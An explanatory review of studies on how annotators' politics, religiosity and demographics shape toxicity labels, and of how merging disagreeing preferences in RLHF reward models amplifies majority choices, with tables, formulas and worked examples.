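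Hettiachchi and colleagues also interviewed nine other workers. Several said they followed the task's instructions even when they disagreed with them, often because a client can refuse to pay for work. One did not always think the content was hate speech, "but uh, you follow the rules". Political differences may therefore be smaller in datasets with detailed guidelines than in the studies by Sap and colleagues, who asked for personal opinions.

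### Comments that Reddit moderators removed

Right-leaning annotators were much more lenient in the dataset from *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023). The dataset consists of comments that Reddit moderators removed between October 2019 and October 2020 for any breach of a forum's rules. For 500 of these comments, the researchers collected judgements from three left-leaning, three centrist and three right-leaning annotators. Nine other annotators judged each comment with its context, the title and image of the post it replied to.

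| Annotators | Majority said toxic, comment alone | Majority said toxic, with context |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 27.4% | 34.8% |
| Centre | 23.4% | 31.0% |
| Right | 10.2% | 4.8% |

Context widened the gap between left and right from 17 to 30 percentage points. This may be because a title and image show which political side a comment attacks. The comments date from the run-up to an American presidential election, and many were political.

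Majority votes exaggerate the difference between the groups' members. A comment counts as toxic only if at least two of the three annotators say so, which makes rare judgements even rarer. Madhyastha and colleagues also report how often at least one annotator said "toxic", and combining this with the majority-vote figure gives a range for the average annotator. Without context, the average right-leaning annotator called between 19% and 22% of comments toxic, and the average left-leaning annotator between 27% and 37%.

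The effect of context is less certain than the difference between the groups. Some people saw the comments with context and others saw them without it. Each person could judge up to 50 comments, so each group could have had as few as 30 people per condition. A few unusually lenient people could have lowered the right-leaning group's figure.

To take part, annotators had to match the researchers' answers on at least seven of eight practice examples, including comments about race and the police. This probably excluded some people with unusual standards, so the difference could be larger in a less selective sample.

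Madhyastha and colleagues accepted workers from any country and let them place themselves on a left-to-right political scale. Theirs is the only one of these datasets not limited to Americans, but "right-leaning" may mean different things in different countries.

### Why the political effect can disappear

These studies do not agree on whether conservatives are stricter, and the content is a likely reason. If conservatives rate one kind of comment higher and another kind lower, the two differences can cancel out in an average. Suppose that a dataset contains 100 racist comments and 200 that only contain swearing, and that people flag them as follows (the numbers are invented):

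| Comments | Flagged by conservatives | Flagged by liberals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 racist comments | 50 | 70 |
| 200 comments with swearing | 70 | 50 |
| All 300 | 120 | 120 |

A regression over all 300 comments would find no political effect, although conservatives and liberals disagree about both the racist comments and those with swearing. The result also depends on the mix of comments. If 200 were racist and 100 contained swearing, the same raters would produce a political difference, with conservatives flagging 135 comments and liberals 165, so liberals would seem stricter.

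Pooling ratings across comments can hide disagreement between groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos show this by simulating two groups that disagree about which of two comments is toxic but whose pooled ratings look alike. They therefore advise researchers never to pool ratings across comments when looking for such disagreement.

Cancellation could explain why conservatives and liberals hardly differed in the regression by Kumar and colleagues, but the regression may instead have missed an overall difference. In *Whose Judgments Count?*, Chen and Lee (2026) reanalysed about 500,000 of the same ratings by comparing people who had rated the same comment. Conservatives were stricter, with ratings 0.207 points higher than liberals' on the scale from 0 to 4, or about a sixth of a standard deviation.

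Chen and Lee held gender, race, sexuality, education and age constant, but not religiosity, which Kumar and colleagues did include. Conservatives may be stricter on average mainly because more of them are religious. If so, the difference would disappear in any regression that holds religiosity constant, even without cancellation. The two analyses also differ in other ways; for example, Chen and Lee used the full scale instead of a cut-off.

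Both explanations could be true. Chen and Lee compared ratings within each comment, but they estimated one political effect for the whole dataset. Their 0.207 could be the net result of conservatives rating racist comments lower and many other comments higher. A regression could test this by estimating a separate political effect for each kind of comment, with and without religiosity. If the opposite effects remained when religiosity was included, that would support the idea that they partly cancel out in the overall estimate.

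Two studies from 2025 fit the idea that the content matters, although neither uses Sap and colleagues' attitude scales. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compares annotators who belong to the group a post targets with those who do not. Outsiders rated posts targeting Asian people as less toxic than members did, but rated posts targeting Black people, LGBTQ+ people or women as more toxic. Averaging over all targets would hide some of these differences. The result for posts targeting Black people also differs from the 15-post study, where Black participants gave slightly higher ratings.

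*Hope vs. Hate* (2025) covers comments on LGBTQ+ news from American media. Even on this topic, annotators' politics affected their disagreements more than their sexual orientation did. This supports Sap and colleagues' main recommendation to dataset builders, which was to measure annotators' beliefs as well as their identity.

### Does Perspective API share these attitudes?

Sap and colleagues also tested whether scores from Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity scorer, match some annotators' ratings more closely than others'. In October 2021, they used it to score the posts from the 571-post study. For each trait, they split the annotators into two groups, such as those above and below the average for racist beliefs, and calculated how closely each group's ratings correlated with Perspective's scores. The table shows their main results, all for ratings of how racist a post was.

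| Posts | Annotators who matched Perspective better | Difference in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Black | Those with more racist beliefs | 0.12 (just short of significance) |
| AAE | Women | 0.22 |
| AAE | Those with more language purism | 0.14 |
| AAE | Those with more traditionalism | 0.10 |
| AAE | White annotators | 0.08 (not significant) |

Sap and colleagues take the result for anti-Black posts as a sign that Perspective underestimates the toxicity of these posts, as annotators with racist beliefs do. The correlations with Perspective's scores, 0.29 for those annotators and 0.17 for annotators with less racist beliefs, are weak evidence for this, because a correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, not whether either set is too low. If annotators with less racist beliefs gave nearly every anti-Black post a high rating, their ratings would vary little,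 and that alone could lower their correlation with any other score.

The number of comparisons is another problem. Sap and colleagues compared annotators on ten traits, for four kinds of posts and two kinds of ratings, which makes 80 tests. They marked 20 differences as at least close to significant, using a threshold that about eight of the 80 tests would pass by chance alone. Some of the 20 are probably real, but it is hard to know which, and Sap and colleagues call the comparison a pilot study. Ratings of anti-Black and AAE posts did not differ significantly by annotators' politics.

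## How much of the disagreement do these traits explain?

Annotators' traits explain only a small part of their disagreement about toxicity. The largest group differences in the survey by Kumar and colleagues are statistically clear, but knowing that an annotator is religious barely helps predict how that person will rate a particular comment. A difference between two group averages can be reliable and still be much smaller than the differences between people in the same group.

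### The share of variation

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) measured how much annotators' traits explain the variation in ratings in each of ten datasets. For each dataset, they fitted a regression that gives every text its own baseline and includes all the recorded traits. This splits the variance (the average squared distance of the ratings from their mean) into a part explained by differences between texts, a part explained by annotators' traits, and an unexplained remainder.

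Disagreement is the variation among people who rate the same text, so the last column excludes differences between texts. Each value in that column is the share for traits divided by the sum of that share and the remainder.

| Dataset | Texts | Traits | Unexplained | Traits as a share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 24.3% | 10.6% | 65.1% | 14% |
| Sap and colleagues (the larger set of posts) | 56.6% | 4.5% | 38.9% | 10% |
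| POPQUORN (Reddit comments) | 29.0% | 2.9% | 68.1% | 4% |

The 10.6% is the highest figure for any of the ten datasets, and it covers opinions and habits as well as demographics. In a survey about the 2012 US presidential election, by contrast, people's traits and attitudes explained 71.9% of the variance in how they voted.

The regression gives each trait the same effect on every text and leaves out combinations of traits, so the true shares could be somewhat higher.

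### Why a clear difference predicts so little

Religiosity had the largest odds ratio of any demographic trait in Kumar and colleagues' survey, at 1.84. For example, a comment that 30% of non-religious annotators would flag would be flagged by about 44% of very religious ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, 37% would flag it. The variance of a yes-or-no answer with probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.233 here. Each group is 7 percentage points from the average, so religiosity contributes 0.07² = 0.0049, or only about 2% of the variance.

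Knowing an annotator's religiosity would not change the best guess about how that person would label the comment. Most people in both groups would not label it toxic, so the best guess for everyone is "not toxic." Religiosity would change the guess only if the share labeling the comment toxic were below 50% in one group and above 50% in the other, for example 43% and 57%.

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, built a model that predicts ratings mainly from the text and uses the annotator's demographics to adjust the prediction mostly when the text leaves it uncertain. This improved predictions mainly for comments that annotators disagreed about and those where the text-based prediction had low confidence.

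### Personal strictness

The POPQUORN dataset shows how much annotators differ for reasons other than demographics. For *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) recruited 262 people whose mix of sex, age and race matched the US population. Each person rated 50 Reddit comments for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5, and each comment received 8.7 ratings on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.29, close to the 0.27 that *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* reports for Kumar and colleagues' data.

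Pei and Jurgens found that Black annotators rated the same comments about 0.29 points higher than white annotators did. Non-binary annotators gave lower ratings than men, while women's ratings did not differ significantly from men's. People aged 60 to 64 rated comments 0.31 points higher than the youngest group did.

Their regression included a separate baseline for each comment but not for each annotator. When Maurer and colleagues added annotator baselines, none of the demographic effects remained significant. The table shows three of these effects, with standard errors in brackets.

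| Comparison | Baselines for comments only | Baselines for comments and annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Black against Asian | 0.183 (0.045) | 0.187 (0.160) |
| White against Asian | −0.105 (0.038) | −0.099 (0.135) |
| Non-binary against men | −0.235 (0.060) | −0.229 (0.215) |

The estimates hardly changed, but their standard errors became about 3.6 times as large, because repeated ratings from one person are not independent. A standard formula for such data says that the variance of a group estimate grows by a factor of

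1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the share of the leftover variation that comes from people being consistently strict or lenient. A standard error 3.6 times as large means a variance about 12.8 times as large. With 50 ratings per person, that makes ρ about 0.24.

Roughly a quarter of the leftover disagreement in POPQUORN comes from some annotators being consistently stricter than others, while the demographic traits together account for about 4% of all disagreement. The 13,036 ratings contain only about as much information on group differences as 1,000 ratings from 1,000 different people.

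With only 262 people, the new analysis cannot rule out racial differences. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between Black and Asian annotators runs from about −0.13 to 0.50. In the much larger survey by Kumar and colleagues, with 20 ratings per batch, the same variation in strictness would make the standard errors about 2.4 times as large, but the religion effect would still be clearly statistically significant.

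### Predicting individual ratings

If personal strictness matters more than demographics, a model should predict ratings better from an annotator's past ratings than from the annotator's group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership improves predictions once a model has learned from the individual, in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

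They used 111,780 ratings by 5,002 of Kumar and colleagues' annotators. Their basic model has a shared part that processes the comment and a separate output layer for each annotator, which learns from that person's ratings. A second version adds a layer for each demographic group, such as each age band. A third version has the same extra layers but assigns annotators to them at random, to check whether any improvement comes merely from the model's larger size.

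Orlikowski and colleagues found that grouping annotators by gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve predictions of their toxicity ratings. For women's ratings, for example, the F1 score averaged over toxic and non-toxic comments was 62.2 without groups, 62.3 with real groups and 62.4 with random groups. The researchers did not test religiosity.

In *Beyond Demographics* (2025), Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues tested combinations of traits by training a language model, Llama 3 8B, on 147,297 ratings from five datasets covering offensiveness, politeness, intimacy, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Some versions received only the text, some also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education, and some received the annotator's identification number.

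For new texts rated by annotators in the training data, the demographic traits improved predictions, but each annotator's identification number improved them much more. Adding the traits to the number brought no substantial further gain. For annotators who were not in the training data, the traits barely helped.

The traits had mostly substituted for the annotator's ID number. POPQUORN's offensiveness data has 17 white women in their fifties with a college degree, but only one Asian man in his early forties with a graduate degree. A profile like his identifies one person, so the model can learn that person's habits. Orlikowski and colleagues found the largest gains for annotators with unique profiles and no consistent gains for those with common ones.

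Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) got a more favourable result from Kumar and colleagues' data in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*. They combined eight traits, including the importance of religion, and raised the F1 score for individual toxicity ratings from 0.543 to 0.645. They argue that the 2023 experiment showed no benefit because a separate layer for each annotator needs more ratings than most annotators provide.

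That is a fair criticism of the 2023 design, but it also weakens their own comparison. The 0.543 comes from a text-only model with the same kind of separate layers, and their other text-only model learned from majority votes. Neither is a single model trained on everyone's individual ratings, so part of the gain could come from comparing against a weak baseline.

Zhang and Çöltekin also kept test comments out of the training data, but not test annotators. Their counts imply that about two-thirds of the test annotators also appeared in training. With eight traits, many of these people probably had rare or unique profiles. Scoring the remaining third separately would show whether the model had learned about groups or only how to recognise individuals.

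### Baseline, shift and residual

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, offer an explanation for these mixed results. They write each yes-or-no judgement as a sum:

judgement = baseline + demographic shift + residual

The baseline is the share of a broad pool that would call the text offensive. The shift is how much an annotator's demographics raise or lower that probability for this text. The residual is everything else about the person and the moment, and it averages zero. If the baseline is 0.40 and the shift is 0.05, the annotator has a 45% chance of calling the text offensive. A yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, so the residual is either 0.55 or −0.45, both far larger in size than the shift.

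Wang and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in people's judgments of the same text each demographic trait explains on its own. They used POPQUORN, the international D3CODE dataset by Davani and colleagues, and DICES, in which people judge conversations with chatbots.

| Dataset | Annotators per text | Most that any one trait explains |
|---|---|---|
| D3CODE | 32.6 | 6.2% |
| POPQUORN | 8.7 | 2.6% |
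| DICES | 81.0 | 1.7% |

The traits include age, gender, race, education and country, but not religion. Overall agreement was between 63% and 71%, and two annotators from the same demographic group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups.

Even figures this small are compatible with sizeable differences between groups. If two groups of equal size flag 40% of texts on average, a trait that explains 1.7% of the variance corresponds to a gap of about 13 points between them, and one that explains 6.2% corresponds to about 24 points. Pairwise agreement also makes group differences look small. In the example with religious and non-religious annotators, a 14-point gap makes pairs from the same group only 2 points more likely to agree than mixed pairs.

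### Why averaging reveals the shift

Suppose that n annotators with the same shift judge a text. Averaging their judgements leaves the baseline and the shift unchanged, because both are the same for every annotator. The residuals vary between annotators. If they are independent and each has variance σ², their sum has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average residual has variance σ²/n and standard deviation σ/√n.

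A yes-or-no judgement with a 0.4 probability of yes has a standard deviation of √(0.4 × 0.6) = 0.49, or 49 percentage points. The table compares this random variation with a shift of five points.

| Independent judgements averaged | Standard deviation of the average | Shift divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 points | 0.1 |
| 5 | 22 points | 0.2 |
| 81 | 5.4 points | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.2 |
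| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 10.2 |

The shift is too small to detect in one person's answer. Even when 81 annotators rate a single text, it is no larger than the usual random variation. It becomes clear across thousands of judgements, but the share of variance it explains does not grow.

The judgements need to cover many texts and come from many people, because a strict annotator is strict about every text. Having more annotators per text also helps trace disagreement to particular groups. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per comment are enough to do this fairly reliably across a dataset, and that adding more helps little. Most datasets in this field have far fewer.

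Averaging also preserves any other influence that the annotators share. If they all come from one website and follow the same instructions, their residuals are not fully independent, and adding more annotators does not remove the shared part. A clear bias in the average label therefore need not come from demographics.

### Gains for groups and populations

Wang and colleagues tested the argument with language models that predicted judgements either from the text alone or with the annotator's demographics. In the version shown here, the models also had to reason about how those demographics might affect the judgement. The researchers tested nine models without further training and also trained four of them on the task. They scored predictions for individual annotators and for each text's whole pool of annotators. Accuracy here is the average of the accuracies on offensive and inoffensive texts.

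| Measure | Text only | With demographics and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy, untrained models | 58.7% | 58.8% |
| Individual accuracy, trained models | 58.3% | 56.5% |
| Pool accuracy, untrained models | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Pool accuracy, trained models | 68.4% | 68.6% |
| Squared error for the pool's share, untrained models | 0.191 | 0.128 |
| Squared error for the pool's share, trained models | 0.120 | 0.075 |

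Demographics did not make predictions for individuals more accurate, but they clearly reduced the error in predicting what share of the pool would find a text offensive. They also reduced the error for demographic groups, but by less.

Some of the gain for the pool may have little to do with real group differences. A model that sees only the text and always gives its most likely answer will give the same answer for every annotator, so its predicted share is either 0 or 1. If 40% of people find a text offensive, a prediction of 0 has a squared error of 0.16. If different profiles lead the model to predict "offensive" for 20% of annotators, the error falls to 0.04, even if it picks the wrong 20%. Testing the model with random profiles, like the random groups in the 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues, would show how much of the gain arises this way.

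There is some evidence that demographics help predict how groups label text. When the models reasoned about demographics, their predictions matched which groups were stricter or more lenient across a dataset better than the text-only predictions did. They were much worse at predicting when a group would react unusually to a particular text, with the best result less than four percentage points above chance.

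### Shifts that depend on the text

Annotators' demographics can shift labels a lot for some texts and not at all for others, as the opposite effects of conservatism on racist posts and swearing suggest. Maurer and colleagues looked for such patterns in four datasets by combining annotators' traits with more than 300 features of the texts, such as the number of slurs or names.

In POPQUORN, hateful words raised older annotators' ratings more than younger annotators' ratings. Men and women also differed in how they rated comments that name people. In D3CODE, women tended to rate comments with prostitution-related slurs higher than men did.

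Some of these patterns probably will not generalise. To check, Maurer and colleagues randomly split D3CODE's annotators into two demographically similar halves that had rated the same comments. Only about half of the clear effects appeared in both. In a hate speech dataset, they also found an apparent link between being Hindu and rating comments with non-standard words as less hateful. They attribute this link to the chance assignment of comments to annotators.

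They analyzed three samples that together make up about 16% of Kumar and colleagues' data. The only traits with a clear effect in all three were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether the annotator wanted it removed. Religiosity appeared in the results only in combination with wanting the comment removed.

But these two answers are almost toxicity ratings themselves. If religious people are stricter, they will probably also want more comments removed, so a regression that holds that answer constant will hide much of the religion effect. The lack of a religion effect in this regression is therefore weak evidence against the difference that Kumar and colleagues found.

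### When a small share matters

A trait that explains 2% of the variance can still bias a dataset's labels consistently. With a 14-point gap in flagging rates between very religious and non-religious annotators, changing a pool from 32% very religious to 68% would raise its average rate by five points. A majority vote can make this increase larger or smaller, depending on how close the comments are to the cut-off.

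| Chance that each annotator flags a comment | Majority of 5 says toxic | Majority of 81 says toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 10% to 15% | Rises from 1% to 3% | Stays near 0% |
| Rises from 40% to 45% | Rises from 32% to 41% | Rises from 3% to 18% |

A five-point shift changes the label of about 9 in 100 comments near the cut-off when each comment has five annotators, and about 15 in 100 when each has 81. Hiring more people from the same pool makes each label less random but does not remove the bias.

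The make-up of the annotator pool therefore matters most when a dataset has many borderline comments, annotators' traits shift the labels in the same direction on most of them, and the pool differs from the people whose standard the labels should represent. It matters much less when nearly everyone agrees about the comments, or when groups' shifts go in opposite directions on different comments and the only aim is to estimate overall toxicity.

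For a filter that serves one person, that person's own past ratings are a better guide than any of these traits. Consistent with this, Kumar and colleagues found larger gains from personal cut-offs than from group ones. Shifts that most annotators share matter more when a developer trains one model for everybody, because they stay in the labels while individual quirks largely average out over a large dataset.

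## What happens when disagreeing annotators are merged into one reward?

When annotators disagree about which of two responses is better, a standard reward model learns how often each response was preferred, but not who preferred it. Training a language model on that reward can then make it produce the majority's choice almost every time, even if only a modest majority preferred it. Which response the majority prefers depends partly on who the annotators are, and AI companies now publish little about that.

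### Who supplies the preferences?

Early papers on RLHF gave some details about their annotators. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) surveyed the people who compared summaries and found that they were more likely to be white and American. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and 19 of them answered an anonymous survey. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that 22% of these respondents were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35. The survey asked about gender, ethnicity, nationality, age and education, but not religion or politics.

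OpenAI also chose contractors partly for their agreement with its researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers aimed for at least 75% agreement with their own answers. This screening probably removed some disagreement before data collection began.

Anthropic, by contrast, let workers use their own common sense about what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reports that these workers all lived in the United States, that 68% were white and that Anthropic did not filter them by agreement. Anthropic did drop comparisons in which the worker had only the weakest preference.

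Chalkidis searched the public documentation of six model families, including models as recent as GPT-5 and Claude 4. OpenAI has published nothing about its annotators since InstructGPT. Anthropic mentions in its documents for Claude 3 and 4 that outside platforms manage its data workers. Google reports considering gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain" data projects but gives no figures. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (September 2026) noted in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that even public preference datasets do not reliably identify which annotator made which choice.

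The main exception is PRISM, an academic dataset from late 2023. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants saw up to four responses to their opening message and rated each one on a slider, recorded as a score from 1 to 100. Every score links to a profile of the person who gave it, including their religion. Participants described their religion in their own words, and the researchers then grouped the answers.

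PRISM records which religion people belong to, but not how important it is to them. Participants also chose their own topics, so a difference between two religious groups' scores could come from the topics they chose. The British and American samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but the dataset as a whole is disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all participants speak English.

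### From votes to a label

The first place where disagreement can disappear is the majority vote. Take again a comment that non-religious annotators flag with probability 0.30 and very religious ones with probability 0.44, in line with the survey by Kumar and colleagues. If p is the probability that each annotator flags the comment, a panel of five calls it toxic with probability:

P(majority says toxic) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

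The three terms are the chances of exactly three, four and five votes for "toxic". A non-religious panel would call the comment toxic 16% of the time, and a very religious panel 39% of the time. Majority voting widens the gap from 14 percentage points to 23, and raises the odds ratio from about 1.8 to 3.3.

On a milder comment, the vote narrows the gap instead. The two groups flag it 10% and 17% of the time, while their panels call it toxic 1% and 4% of the time.

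The calculation assumes that annotators vote independently and that 0.30 and 0.44 are the probabilities for this comment. These figures could instead be averages over a dataset in which nearly everyone flags some comments and almost nobody flags the rest. Votes would then rarely be close, and the panels would usually agree.

### From choices to a score

Developers can take a majority vote on preference pairs or train on every annotator's choice. Training on every choice keeps the minority's answers in the data, but the reward model still merges everyone's answers into one score.

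Suppose that 70% of annotators prefer response A with probability 0.9, and the other 30% prefer response B with probability 0.9. Across the whole pool, A wins:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, log(0.66 ÷ 0.34), which is also about 0.66. A pool in which everybody chose A 66% of the time would produce the same gap, so the reward model cannot distinguish two groups with strong opposing views from one group with a weak preference.

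The merged score in the example matches neither group's preferences. Reward models trained separately on each group's choices would both have a 2.2-point gap, with A ahead for the larger group and B ahead for the smaller.

Majority voting would make A's lead larger. If five people from this pool compared A and B, A would win the vote 78% of the time. Training on these votes would give a gap of about 1.27, nearly twice as large as without voting, even though the annotators and their opinions are the same.

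### From a score to a model's behaviour

The last stage of RLHF can magnify the gap much further. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the formula for a language model that has reached the ideal balance between earning reward and staying close to its starting point:

(probability of A ÷ probability of B) after training = (the same ratio before training) × exp(score gap ÷ penalty weight)

A larger penalty weight keeps the model closer to its starting point. With a gap of 0.66, a weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the model becomes about 760 times as likely to write A as B.

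| Penalty weight | How many times likelier A is than B | A's share, if these are the only two responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 760 | 99.9% |

With a weight of 1, the model would write A exactly as often as the annotators chose it, but with a weight of 0.1, it would almost never write B, even though 30% of people strongly prefer B.

Some developers have used much smaller weights, with 0.02 for InstructGPT and 0.001 in Anthropic's 2022 experiments. At those weights, the formula would give B a probability close to zero. But in practice, training stops before the model reaches the ideal, and a language model cannot adjust the probability of every response separately. The result also depends on the starting model. If it was 1,000 times likelier to write B, a factor of 760 would still leave B slightly ahead. So 760 shows how strong the amplification could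 be, and is not a forecast for any real model.

The next table shows why the mix of annotators matters. It varies only the sizes of the two groups, keeping their opinions and the penalty weight of 0.1 the same.

| Share of annotators in the group that prefers A | A wins | Score gap | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | A is 760 times likelier |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | A is 5 times likelier |
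| 50% | 50% | 0 | Equally likely |
| 45% | 46% | −0.16 | B is 5 times likelier |
| 30% | 34% | −0.66 | B is 760 times likelier |

Near an even split, replacing a tenth of the annotators reverses the result.

These groups disagree much more sharply than religious and non-religious annotators do about toxicity, but smaller differences could matter too. If one group chose A 57% of the time and the other chose it 43% of the time, a pool with 70% of its annotators from the first group would still make A about three times as likely as B. Toxicity ratings alone cannot show whether religious and non-religious annotators differ that much when choosing between responses.

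### More than two responses

With only two responses, the one that most comparisons favour gets the higher score, but with three or more, a response can get the highest score even though most annotators prefer another one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) explains this by hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the annotator's identity.

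They proved that, when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count, a measure that some elections use. For n possible responses, the Borda count of response a is the average probability that it wins a comparison:

Borda(a) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ P(a preferred to b), summed over all responses b

This happens because training adjusts the scores until each response's total predicted wins against all opponents match its actual wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores from growing without limit. A response with a higher score always has more total predicted wins, so the order of the scores must match the order of the Borda counts.

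Suppose a user asks for a joke, and the possible responses are a joke with a swear word, the same joke without it, and a refusal. Sixty percent of the annotators prefer the swearing joke to the clean joke and the clean joke to the refusal. The other 40 percent like the clean joke best and the swearing joke least. The table leaves out each response's comparison with itself, which does not affect the order.

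| Response | Wins against the swearing joke | Wins against the clean joke | Wins against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Clean joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The clean joke gets the highest score, although 60% of annotators prefer the swearing joke to it. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages puts the clean joke about 0.3 points ahead. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained model would write the clean joke about 20 times as often as the swearing one.

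Nobody ranks the refusal first, but without it the swearing joke would win. The choice of responses to compare can therefore change which group's preference wins, even if the annotators stay the same.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also benefit from misreporting their preferences. If the 60% pretended to prefer the refusal to the clean joke, the clean joke's average would fall to 40% and the swearing joke would win. A single paid annotator who sees a few pairs could hardly change the result this way, but an organised group might.

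Borda counts also ignore how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot that can tell students about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80% of users come from richer families and would slightly prefer other content, information about the grant loses most comparisons. Yet if including it took 1 point of benefit from each of those users and gave 10 to each of the others (invented figures), the average user would gain 1.2 points. Giving more weight to strong preferences, however, risks letting a small group with extreme views dominate.

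The reward model does rank responses by their average benefit if the hidden differences act like the same random noise on every response. Toxicity judgements do not fit this condition well, since conservatives are more lenient than liberals about racist posts and stricter about swearing. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

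The Borda result assumes unlimited data, randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give any response any score, so real reward models follow it only approximately. But merging standards visibly affects models trained on real data too. In Anthropic's 2022 dataset, workers chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and judged harmfulness in others. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together. They then tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

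| Training data | Harmful answer gets the higher score | Agreement with annotators about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The merged reward model applied an intermediate standard that matched neither set of instructions. The instructions, not the workers' beliefs, caused this difference, and the two sets conflict more directly than most people's values do, so merging annotators with different beliefs would probably have a smaller effect.

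### What annotators disagree about

In ordinary preference data, most disagreement seems to be about style or unclear requests, not values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2025) obtained the individual annotations behind two datasets whose creators had released only combined versions. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, each judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

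The researchers counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

Zhang and colleagues then read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

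| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unclear task:** the prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 38% | 44% |
| **Style:** format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals:** safety | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusals:** what the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
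| **Refusals:** one response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusals:** both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors:** false or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Three of the researchers separately classified 50 new pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately (a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2), so the exact percentages are uncertain. Still, length was the most common cause of annotator disagreement in both datasets, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

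No category covers moral, political or religious values. The closest are safety, whether to comply or refuse, and how to refuse. In HelpSteer2, these make up only 4% of the causes. In MultiPref, they affect 20% to 41% of diverging pairs (roughly 8% to 16% of all pairs), depending on how much the categories overlap. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains much of the difference.

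Even when annotators disagree about a refusal, their values may not be the reason. One annotator may just dislike a refusal that lectures the user. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare annotators by their traits, so their results do not show whether religious annotators, for instance, prefer different refusals. The results do suggest that annotators' values have little effect on how they judge responses to most everyday requests, and that any effect is more likely in data about harmful or sensitive requests.

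### How reward models handle the disagreement

Ideally, a reward model would give two responses similar scores when annotators are divided. Zhang and colleagues trained several reward models from Meta's Llama 3 8B language model and tested them on 500 pairs from each dataset. They trained one type to predict the helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, after combining each response's scores into one. Its scores for the two responses differed by 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they had strong preferences on both sides, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The model therefore scored pairs with strong disagreement more like pairs with agreement than like ties.

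In MultiPref, training the Bradley-Terry reward model on every annotator's choice instead of the majority label made it less confident in general, but no better at distinguishing the pairs that divided annotators. On pairs where annotators agreed, the average probability it gave the response it scored higher fell from 79% with majority labels to 67% with all labels.

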